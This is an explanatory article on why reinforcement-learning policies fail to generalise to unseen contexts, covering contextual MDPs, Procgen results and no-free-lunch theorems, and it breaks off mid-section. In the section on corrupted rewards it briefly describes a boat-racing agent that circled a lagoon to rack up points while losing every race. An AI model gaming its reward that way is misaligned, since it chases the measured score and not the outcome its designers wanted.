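# Why no reinforcement-learning policy generalises to every context, and what learned invariances can do about it

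## What it means for a policy to generalise to a new context

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers have used it to play Atari games, control the plasma in fusion reactors and steer balloons through the stratosphere. For a long time, researchers mostly tested each agent in the environment where it had trained. Zero-shot generalisation concerns agents that train in some environments and must then perform in different ones without further training.

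In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a single vocabulary to describe several competing formalisms for this problem. They argued that no policy will generalise to every new environment, but that training in several environments can still teach a policy what to ignore or adapt to, provided that the new environments differ from the old ones in familiar ways and not by too much.

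### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. An episode is one run through the environment, from a starting position to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during that run. CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simple example. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles that kill on contact. The episode ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or has used up 1,000 time steps. Only the coin carries a reward, so the return is either zero or one fixed amount.

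The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p$ over starting states. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Over an episode of $H$ steps its expected return is

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

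where the average runs over the chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices. An MDP describes one environment. To ask about new ones, the model needs a way to hold many environments at once.

### Contexts

In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) called a hidden parameter that stays fixed throughout an interaction the context, and a model that contains one a contextual MDP. Their example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These characteristics stay the same during a visit and affect how the visitor behaves, but the website cannot observe them directly.

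Kirk and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the full state is a pair $(s,c)$ that includes the context. At the start of an episode the environment draws a context $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ and then a starting position that may depend on $c$. The context then stays fixed, so the probability of moving from $(s,c)$ to $(s',c')$ is zero whenever $c'\neq c$. The context may affect the starting position, the physics, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. Their definition allows the agent to observe the context or not, and both cases occur in practice. In one of their examples, a doctor treating a new patient has part of the context in the medical history and has to infer the rest.

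Treating the context as fixed for a whole episode is a simplification. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects that real contexts often change during an episode, as when a robot steps from pavement onto grass and the friction changes, or when its own actions drain its battery. The definition still covers most experiments in the field, because their designers keep the context fixed within each episode.

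Much of this research uses Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced. In each game, a program generates levels from a number called the seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Each game therefore fits the definition of a contextual MDP, with each seed as a context and each level as a member of the family. The agent receives a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

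For the easy version of the games, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps and testing on the full distribution of levels. Their default protocol is harder and uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. The easy protocol is still in use. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on all easy levels, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) starts its test levels at seed 200 to exclude the training levels. The two test sets measure nearly the same thing because 200 levels are a tiny share of what the generator can produce.

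### The generalisation gap

Write $C_{train}$ for the contexts in which the agent trains and $C_{test}$ for those in which researchers test it. Restricting a contextual MDP $\mathcal{M}$ to a subset $C'$ of its contexts, written $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$, means drawing contexts from $C'$ alone and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The score of a policy in a contextual MDP is its expected return, averaged over contexts:

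$$\mathbf{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M}_c)\right].$$

Zero-shot generalisation is then $\mathbf{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}})$, for a policy whose training took place entirely in $C_{train}$. The rule is strict about training, since it forbids both practice in the test contexts and data from them. It does allow the policy to take the history of the current episode as an input, so the agent may still change how it acts as the episode unfolds. The generalisation gap $G(\pi)$ is the policy's score in the training contexts, $J_{train}(\pi)$, minus its score in the test contexts, $J_{test}(\pi)$:

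$$G(\pi)=J_{train}(\pi)-J_{test}(\pi).$$

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues used a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels, then compared their scores on the training levels with their scores on new ones. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between the two scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

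A policy can have a small gap between its training and test scores and still perform badly. An agent that presses buttons at random will score about the same in training and in testing, so its gap will be close to zero. A researcher can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse on the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by their test scores and using the gap as a secondary measure, for instance to compare methods with similar test scores.

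A large gap also needs to be read against the score of a random policy. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of heist, a Procgen game that gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. After 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on 100 held-out levels, a gap of 3.94. A policy that chose among the 15 actions at random scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels. The trained agents therefore scored roughly twice as much as the random policy on the training levels, but about the same as it on the held-out levels. This result comes from a single preprint that used one algorithm and an unusual training configuration, though Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' published heist curve also ends near the random score.

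A trained network can give more than one policy, because it outputs a probability for each action and a tester can either draw an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In another game, miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they drew actions from the probabilities and 0.60 when the same networks always took the most likely action. A random policy scored 1.17. The same networks therefore ranged from worse than chance to five times better, depending on a setting that most of the published Procgen code Keshari audited never specifies explicitly at the point of evaluation.

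### Factors of variation

Procgen seeds don't indicate how two levels differ. Level 7 may differ from level 8 in its colours, the length of its path, the number of enemies, or all of these. In other environments, the experimenter sets each difference between contexts by hand, and each property that can differ is called a factor of variation. Gravity and friction are common choices. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, gives them as typical contexts and defines separate training and evaluation distributions over contexts.

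Kirk and colleagues explain the kinds of test with an example that varies friction and gravity. The agent trains in contexts where one factor lies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Plotted with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, these contexts form two sides of a square that meet at the corner (1, 1).

A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because the pair lies on one of those sides. A test at (0.5, 0.5) is combinatorial interpolation: training covered friction of 0.5 and gravity of 0.5, but never both at once. At (1.1, 1.5) both values lie outside the range of training, and the test is one of extrapolation. (Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the region that straight lines between training contexts fill in. That region is a triangle here, and (0.5, 0.5) falls outside it, so the definition by values seen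 separately is the one that fits their own example.)

Pushing a box across a flat floor makes the difficulty concrete. For a box of unit mass, the force that keeps it sliding is friction times gravity, $f\times g$. Now take a policy that has settled on a different rule and pushes with force $f+g-1$. With gravity at 1, both rules give $f$. With friction at 1, both give $g$. They agree in every training context, so no amount of training in those contexts could separate them, and they come apart only when both factors move:

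| Test context (friction, gravity) | What training covered | Kind of test | Force needed | Force under the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | this pair | interpolation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | each value, never together | combinatorial interpolation | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.5) | neither value | extrapolation | 1.65 | 1.60 |

At (0.5, 0.5) the agent with the wrong rule does not push. Training on a few contexts in which friction and gravity varied together would have exposed the error, so Kirk and colleagues expect such training to make generalisation easier.

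They also rank the tests by expected difficulty, based on reasoning rather than measurement. Interpolation along an ordered factor such as gravity should be easiest, followed by new combinations involving unordered factors such as object type, then extrapolation along ordered factors, and finally extrapolation to types that never appeared in training. For either kind of extrapolation, they see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly" under standard methods.

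### Four ways to handle a factor

Some factors ought to make no difference to what the agent does. The colour of a wall is one, in most games. A policy is invariant to a factor when changing that factor, and nothing else, leaves its choice of action as it was. Split the context into the factor $u$ and everything else $v$, and let $\phi$ be the function that turns a state and a context into what the agent observes. A policy that acts on its current observation is invariant to $u$ if

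$$\pi(\cdot\,|\,\phi(s,(u_1,v)))=\pi(\cdot\,|\,\phi(s,(u_2,v)))$$

for every $s$ and $v$ and any two values $u_1$ and $u_2$. The same definition applies to a representation, the internal encoding that a network computes before it chooses an action. Invariance is no guarantee of competence. A policy that always walks right is invariant to everything.

Kirk and colleagues describe four ways to make a policy cope with a factor that will change, and these differ mainly in what the designer must know beforehand.

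A designer who knows that colour will change, and that it is irrelevant, can build in the invariance by converting every image to greyscale before it reaches the policy. The policy then ignores colour in all contexts, including colours that nobody anticipated. But if colour does matter, for example because a key's colour decides which door it opens, the greyscale image omits information the policy needs. Softer versions add a penalty during training. In 2021 Raileanu and Fergus penalised representations that revealed how much of the episode had passed, because the best move in Procgen does not depend on elapsed time but a network can use it to memorise training levels. Any such preference for one solution over others that fit the training data equally well is an inductive bias.

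Without that knowledge, the designer can regularise the network, which means pushing it towards simple solutions. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that no decision can depend on one particular combination of features, and an information bottleneck limits how much of the observation can influence the action. These methods are based on the assumption that simple policies generalise better, and they do not target colour or any other specific factor. The assumption fails when the simplest feature that works in training is spurious, meaning that it predicts the right action in the training contexts but not in the test contexts.

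The invariance can also come from the training contexts themselves. Suppose the exit is always on the left, behind a blue door in one group of levels and a red door in another. A rule based on colour that works in one group fails in the other, while a rule based on position works in both. A method that keeps only what works in every group will therefore keep position and drop colour, without being told that colour is irrelevant. In 2020, Sonar and colleagues built a method on this idea that seeks a representation from which the same choice of action is best in all training contexts. The variety of the training contexts limits what such a method can learn to ignore. If the exit is on the left in every training level, comparing the levels cannot show that position is unreliable, and the policy will fail on a test level with the exit on the right.

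A policy should not be invariant to friction, because the right push depends on it. Biedenkapp gives a minimal case. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if they differ. If both contexts are equally likely and the observation does not reveal which one holds, every policy earns an average of 0.5 on a single choice. Over an episode of ten such choices in the same context, an adaptive policy can use the reward from its first guess to get the other nine right, for an expected return of 9.5, against 5 for any policy that ignores what has happened so far. In practice, adaptive policies use a network with memory, or a separate network that estimates the context from recent observations. They are often trained across randomly varied simulator settings (domain randomisation).

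### The limit and its two conditions

Kirk and colleagues' claim about training in several contexts concerns the third of these approaches, learned invariance. It applies when the designer has no specific inductive bias to offer and ordinary regularisation is not enough. In this case, they write, "we cannot expect a policy to generalise to arbitrary contexts." Training in several contexts can still help if the factors that vary among those contexts are the same ones that vary between training and testing, and if their values in testing are "not far from those in training". The policy can then learn either to be invariant to these factors or to adapt to them.

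The survey calls this limit a kind of "no free lunch" analogy, after theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready, but does not develop the analogy. It also says that guarantees of generalisation are "almost certainly impossible" to prove from the structure of a contextual MDP alone. It acknowledges that it does not prove this, but notes how easily one could design a family of environments that defeats generalisation. Biedenkapp's two-valued context provides an example. Suppose a policy is trained only in context 0, where action 1 is always rewarded, and tested in context 1, where action 1 is never rewarded. Its score falls from perfect to zero, and nothing in the training data could have been used to predict this. The survey leaves theoretical work on generalisation out of its scope, so it offers no theorem to support the conditions either.

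The conditions are also loosely worded. Kirk and colleagues say only that a policy can learn under them, and do not say how many training contexts it needs. The number matters in Procgen, where the same generator produces the training and test levels, so the factors are the same. Even so, after training on 200 levels of heist, Keshari's agents did no better than chance on new ones. It is impossible to say whether the new levels also meet the condition on nearness, because seeds have no distances between them, so level 201 is no closer to level 200 than level 90,000 is.

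Distance can be measured for friction and gravity, but "not far" still has no single meaning. If each factor is considered separately, (0.5, 0.5) is at no distance from the training contexts, because training covered both values, while (1.1, 1.5) lies outside both ranges. In a straight line to the nearest training context, the two points are almost equally far away, at 0.50 and 0.51. The agent with the wrong rule for pushing boxes falls short by 0.25 at the first point but only 0.05 at the second.

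## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they prove about new contexts

A no-free-lunch theorem proves that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Kirk and colleagues cite no theorem where they make their "no free lunch" analogy, but elsewhere they twice cite a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready on optimisation. A theorem Wolpert published in 1996 is closer to their claim, because it concerns cases the learner has never seen.

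### Prediction and search

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples with their correct answers and produces a rule for answering new ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counted only the mistakes the rule makes outside its training examples, which he called off-training-set error. He proved that every learner has the same average off-training-set error over all possible problems, if each problem is given equal weight.

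Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Let $X$ be a finite set of questions, $Y$ the set of possible answers, and $f$ the function that assigns each question its correct answer. A learner $A$ sees the answers for a training set $X_m$, and $L_A(f,X_m)$ is the share of the remaining questions that it then gets wrong. If every function $f$ is equally likely, then

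$$\mathbb{E}_f\left[L_A(f,X_m)\right]=\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

for every learner and every training set that leaves some questions out. With two possible answers, the expected error is one half. The proof rests on one observation: when all functions are equally likely, the answers in the training set carry no information about any other answer. Each answer to an unseen question therefore keeps its probability of $1/|Y|$, whatever the learner has seen.

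Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about search. An algorithm looks for a low value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one new point after another, and can use each result to choose the next point. Let $\Phi$ be any measure of how good the values are after $m$ evaluations. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the theorem, the sum

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi\,|\,f,m,A)$$

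is the same for every search algorithm $A$. An algorithm that always moves downhill is then no better at finding low points, over all functions, than one that always moves uphill.

The search theorem could describe training, when an algorithm tries out policies and measures their returns. It describes a zero-shot test poorly, because the policy is then more like a supervised learner tested on unseen inputs.

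### Eight contexts and 256 worlds

The theorem carries over to reinforcement learning if contexts replace the questions and actions replace the answers. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and must turn left or right, after which the episode ends. The door in front of it is blue or red, and each of two lamps is on or off. Three features with two values each give $2^3=8$ contexts. In every context, one turn earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. A world is a complete list of the correct turn for each context, so there are $2^8=256$ possible worlds.

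The agent trains in four of the contexts until it always earns the reward. At least two simple rules fit what it has seen. Under the colour rule, the agent turns left at a blue door and right at a red one. Under the lamp rule, it turns left when the lamps match and right when they differ.

| Door | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | In training? | Colour rule | Lamp rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | off | off | yes | left | left |
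| blue | on | on | yes | left | left |
| red | off | on | yes | right | right |
| red | on | off | yes | right | right |
| blue | off | on | no | left | right |
| blue | on | off | no | left | right |
| red | off | off | no | right | left |
| red | on | on | no | right | left |

Training has established the correct turn in four contexts but not in the other four, so $2^4=16$ possible worlds remain. In each unseen context, turning left is correct in 8 of these worlds and turning right is correct in the other 8. A policy that follows the colour rule makes four correct turns in the unseen contexts in 1 world, three in 4 worlds, two in 6, one in 4, and none in 1. The lamp rule has the same distribution of scores, as does every other policy that makes a definite choice in each context. Each of these policies averages two correct turns out of four across the 16 worlds, the same as tossing a coin.

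More training on the contexts a policy has already seen doesn't help it choose correctly in an unseen one. Suppose there are eight contexts, and in each the correct turn is either left or right. After the policy has learned the correct turn in seven of them, two possible worlds are still consistent with its training. Turning left in the eighth context is correct in one of these worlds, and turning right is correct in the other.

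The policy earns 1 in training and 0.5 on average in unseen contexts, so its average generalisation gap is 0.5. A test on all eight contexts would average 0.75, because it would include the four training contexts. Wolpert excludes training cases for this reason.

The corridor also meets both of Kirk and colleagues' conditions. The three features that vary between training and testing also vary within the training contexts, and the agent has seen both values of each. It has even seen every pair of values, such as a red door with the first lamp on. Each unseen context differs from three of the training contexts in only one feature. Yet 16 worlds remain. Familiar factors and nearby values can help only if the right action depends on those factors in some regular way. The two conditions omit this premise, although Kirk and colleagues write elsewhere in the survey that any specific problem will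 probably need some assumption about the structure its contexts share.

### The average case and the worst case

Wolpert's theorem concerns an average over problems. A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives a worst-case version. If a learner sees no more than half of the possible cases, there is a task on which its expected error over all cases is at least one quarter, while another learner makes no errors. The corridor shows where the quarter comes from. An agent that has mastered half of the contexts and guesses in the rest is wrong a quarter of the time on average across the possible worlds, so its error in at least one world must be at least that high.

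Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that this version keeps what is valuable in Wolpert's result without the doubtful assumption that all worlds are equally likely. If the lamp rule holds, a policy that follows the colour rule earns no reward in the unseen contexts, however improbable that world is.

The worst-case version also does not make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results about predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones. For every learner in his setting, another succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so some learners are strictly better than others but none is best.

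Kirk and colleagues' sentence about arbitrary contexts is a worst-case claim, and so is their unproved remark that the structure of a contextual MDP alone cannot guarantee generalisation. The corridor example proves that remark for unseen contexts. All 256 worlds are contextual MDPs, and any policy that training produces earns at most half of the available reward in the unseen contexts of at least one of the 16 remaining worlds.

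### A theorem for agents that act over many steps

The corridor example leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning difficult, because each episode lasts only one step. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a worst-case theorem for decision processes of any length, in which the agent may use everything it has observed so far. The paper is about rewards that mislead the agent. In 2016, for example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

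In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns this into the reward that the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, meaning the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment of a class $\mathcal{M}$. If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for any policy $\pi$

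$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi)\;\geq\;\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\check\pi).$$

No policy, in other words, can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one, in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true returns in the two environments add up to $t$.

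Suppose that an episode lasts 100 steps, and that in one environment the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. The best return in the mirror image is also 90, because the policy that earned 10 now earns $100-10$. A policy that earns 90 in the original has no regret there, but it earns 10 in the mirror image, where its regret is 80. A policy that earns 50 in both has a regret of 40 in each. Any policy's two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them must be 40 or more.

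Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot would observe the same thing whether the false reward was the one for showering or the one for baking cakes, so it may be collecting a false reward whichever it does.

The authors do not find their result surprising, because if any corruption is possible, observed rewards have no connection with true ones. The theorem is about the meaning of rewards in one environment. It bears on new contexts only indirectly, if we treat the hidden corruption function as a context that the agent never observes. Its proof, like the corridor example, relies on two worlds that supply identical data but require opposite behaviour. The agent in the corridor could learn the correct turn in an unseen context by trying it, but no amount of further experience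 would show the robot which reward is real.

Assumptions can overcome this limit, but not every plausible assumption is enough. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that some states are known to be safe, that only a limited number of the others are corrupt, and that the environment is easy to move around in. They proved that even then, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to allow for the corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

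### The objection to equal weights

Critics usually object that Wolpert's average assumes there is nothing to learn. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues made the same criticism in 1995, writing that equal weights define "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible." It is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly in such a universe.

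Wolpert replies in his 2020 chapter that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not believe that they describe the world. He writes an algorithm's performance as a sum over problems, with each problem's probability multiplied by a term for how the algorithm performs on it. An algorithm therefore does well when it suits the problems that are likely to occur. Suppose that in the corridor the colour rule holds with probability $p$ and the lamp rule with probability $1-p$. In the unseen contexts, a policy that follows the colour rule then has an expected score of $p$, and a policy that follows the lamp rule has an expected score of $1-p$. Choosing between these policies requires knowing which of the 16 worlds are more likely, not just that they are not equally likely.

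Wolpert also averages over all possible probability distributions, and again finds that every algorithm performs equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this still leaves an assumption to defend, because Wolpert now has to justify giving all distributions equal weight, and that he has not done so. They also ask what the probability of a learning problem could mean. If it is a degree of belief, someone has to defend that belief, and if it is a physical chance, someone has to explain what process generates the problems.

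The objection to equal weights holds against the stronger claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent, because that claim does not follow without equal weights or some other suitably symmetrical distribution. But the worst-case theorem does not rely on equal weights, so the objection does not affect it.

### Simple worlds

Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simpler problems more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A short program can print a million ones, while a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record. They prove a result that they call "extremely weak". Under a prior that favours short programs, some learner has an expected error below one half on unseen cases, provided that the problem is large enough and training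 covers all but a fixed number of cases.

They also show how a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its training data can fail. Take the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and let the correct label of each be its first digit. If the learner trains on the first eight strings, every training label is 0. The simplest rule is that the label is always 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If the training strings had been chosen by coin toss, the learner would very probably have found the right rule. The example breaks Kirk and colleagues' condition that the same factors must vary, because the first digit, the only one that mattered, never varied in training. So even in a simple world, a learner that prefers simple rules can fail because of which contexts it trained on.

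Deep neural networks offer some evidence that such a preference exists in practice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a larger version of the corridor, with seven binary features and therefore 128 possible inputs. Averaged over all target functions, the error outside the training set is 0.5 for any learner. On the simpler targets, however, both a deep network and a learner restricted to simple rules did better than chance.

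In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested whether real problems are simple. If all strings of $n$ bits are equally likely, the chance that some program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string can print it is at most $2^{1-k}$. For a saving of 20 bits, that is about one in 524,000. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including images and tables, and often saved far more than chance could explain. They also found that networks designed for images generalised on data with no spatial structure, such as airline delays. They conclude that the limits in the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to real datasets, because these datasets share a common structure.

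Their results are good evidence against equal weights as a description of real data. They are weaker evidence about new contexts, because the paper's mathematical guarantees concern fresh examples from the same source as the training data. A preference for simplicity would rule out many of the 16 worlds in the corridor, but it may not decide between the colour rule and the lamp rule, because both are short. The colour rule looks shorter because it mentions one feature instead of two, but the two rules would be equally short in a language with a single word for "the lamps match". Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of programming language can matter a good deal in small examples, although they expect the effect to disappear in larger ones.

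Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. The two sides essentially agree on the mathematics, since Lattimore and Hutter say that they have replaced the equal weights, but they still dispute whether anyone is entitled to assume that the world is simple.

### Learners that need a model

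Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this dispute starts from a mistaken view of learning algorithms. The theorems treat a learner as a function that takes only data and returns a rule. Many standard methods also need a model, such as a set of candidate rules, and the user has to supply a new one for each application. One can then ask whether a method makes good use of the model it is given.

Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ the rule with the fewest mistakes on $n$ training examples. If training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in $\mathcal{F}$ by at most

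$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

For one-step choices like those in the corridor, with 1,000 candidate rules and 200 training contexts, the bound is 0.13. With all 256 corridor rules and four training contexts, it is 0.83, which is useless because a coin toss has an error of only 0.5. A useful guarantee requires a restricted set of rules or a lot of data. By the same calculation, the opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the worst rule in the set.

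Cross-validation chooses between learners by testing them on data held back from training. In 1996 Wolpert showed that, averaged equally over all possible worlds, it is no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner that did worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation approaches the best of the candidates, and anti-cross-validation the worst. Wolpert objects that such guarantees count errors on cases already seen and treat the unknown world as given. Both results can be true, because if all worlds are equally likely, every candidate will on average be wrong on half of the unseen cases, so picking the best is no better than picking the worst.

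In reinforcement learning, a designer who converts images to greyscale supplies a model, the set of policies that ignore colour. In the corridor, only the lamp rule would then fit the training data, whether or not colour decides the reward. The model is harder to identify when the policy is a large network. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and for 200 training contexts the formula gives an upper bound of about 235 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. More refined measures of complexity can replace the number of rules in the formula. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the method is hard to separate from the model in deep networks, and that the success of these networks still lacks a good explanation.

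### Hume's problem and local facts

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces this debate back to David Hume. In 1739–40, Hume argued that even after seeing two things occur together many times, we have no reason to infer anything about cases beyond our experience. He reasoned that logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. Past experience cannot prove it either, because relying on past experience already assumes this resemblance.

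Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems with the first part of Hume's argument, about what logic can prove. The theorems do not show that experience is no guide. A sceptic still needs Hume's charge of circularity to show that, so the theorems do not make Hume's problem any worse.

One response is to look for a single rule that covers all inductive reasoning. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. They suggest that it formalises the best possible inductive inference. But a sceptic can accept the formalism and still ask why the world should favour short programs.

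The philosopher John Norton takes the opposite view. In his material theory of induction, inductive inferences are justified by facts about the particular subject, not by a universal rule. The two rules for pushing a box, one multiplying friction by gravity and the other adding them, show how this might work. Both fit the training data and both are short, so a preference for simplicity is little help. An engineer who knows that friction on a level floor is proportional to the weight of the box can immediately reject the rule that adds them. Because that knowledge is about boxes and floors, it would not help the engineer choose between the colour rule and the lamp rule.

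Elliott Sober has similarly argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this local view closer to how people actually reason in science, but they doubt that it defeats scepticism, because the law of friction itself rests on earlier experiments, and generalising from those required further assumptions. Norton also rejects every formal scheme for induction, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept such schemes if the user supplies the local assumptions as an input.

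### From possible worlds to this one

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a perfect training score does not by itself imply anything about contexts absent from training. Predicting success in new contexts requires an assumption about how they relate to the old ones, and mathematics alone cannot provide it. The assumption may come from physics or from how a program generates its levels. It may also come from tests in other new contexts, but then one must assume that the results apply to untested contexts too.

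The theorems do not imply that the policy is likely to fail. Keshari's agents did no better than chance on new levels of heist, but they easily beat chance on new levels of miner when they sampled their actions. The theorems apply to both games in the same way, so they cannot explain the difference. Goldblum and colleagues also warn against confusing a learning problem on which a learner generalises poorly with an unusual test input on which one trained model fails. A policy's success or failure in a new level neither confirms nor refutes the theorems.

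How much the agent can learn from another trial also depends on the premise. Suppose the agent in the corridor enters a fifth context and the colour rule gives the correct turn. If only the colour rule or the lamp rule could have held, this trial shows that the colour rule holds. Without that premise, 8 worlds remain possible, and in each of the other three contexts, each turn is correct in 4 of them.

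## Theorems on learning an invariance from several training contexts

An assumption about the corridor can make up for contexts the agent never entered, but only if the agent trained in the right ones. Suppose the designer knows that the correct turn depends on exactly one of the three features, but not which feature or which of its values means left. Only six of the 256 possible worlds fit this description, two for each feature, because either value could mean left.

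Three digits describe each context. The first gives the colour of the door (0 for blue, 1 for red), and the other two give the states of the first and second lamps (0 for off, 1 for on). A left turn is 0 and a right turn is 1. The agent trained in 000, 011, 101 and 110, where the correct turns were 0, 0, 1 and 1. Only the colour of the door matches these turns. The first lamp's digits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second's are 0, 1, 1, 0, and reversing any of the three features also fails to match. The colour rule must therefore hold, and the agent can turn correctly in all four unseen contexts. The first two contexts would have been enough, because a correct left turn in 000 rules out the three reversed rules and a correct left turn in 011 rules out both lamps.

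Now suppose the agent trains in 000, 001, 110 and 111, again with correct turns 0, 0, 1 and 1. The first lamp is on whenever the door is red and off whenever it is blue, so two rules fit:

| Context | In training? | Turn if the door decides | Turn if the first lamp decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | left | left |
| 001 | yes | left | left |
| 110 | yes | right | right |
| 111 | yes | right | right |
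| 010 | no | left | right |
| 011 | no | left | right |
| 100 | no | right | left |
| 101 | no | right | left |

The two rules disagree in every unseen context, but during training they produce the same actions and earn the same rewards. Any objective that depends only on those actions and rewards therefore gives both rules the same score. A built-in preference for colours over lamps would break the tie, but nothing in the training data supports that preference.

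Kirk and colleagues' first condition is that the factors that differ between training and testing must also vary within training. The second set of contexts meets this condition because every feature takes both values, but the door and the first lamp always vary together. CoinRun has the same flaw. The coin always lies at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward.

### A factor that never varies

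Suppose the second lamp is off in every training context. For any rule that fits the training data, there is another that makes the same turn when this lamp is off and the opposite turn when it is on. Both rules fit the data equally well, however many times the agent repeats the training contexts. Training data alone therefore cannot show whether a factor matters if that factor never varied. The same argument applies to gravity in a simulator or the angle of a camera.

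An assumption can still decide between the rules. In the corridor example, the designer knows that only one feature matters, which excludes the second rule because it depends on two. Kirk and colleagues' condition is therefore needed when the invariance must be learned from the data, and even then it is not sufficient.

### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians met this problem when they tried to separate the causes of something from its other correlates. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method that compares data from several conditions, which they call environments and which correspond to contexts here. The method looks among candidate variables $X_1,\dots,X_p$ for the direct causes of a target $Y$, such as the activity of a gene.

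They assume that some set of variables $S^*$ has the same linear relationship to the target in every context $c$:

$$Y^c=\mu+X^c\gamma^*+\varepsilon^c.$$

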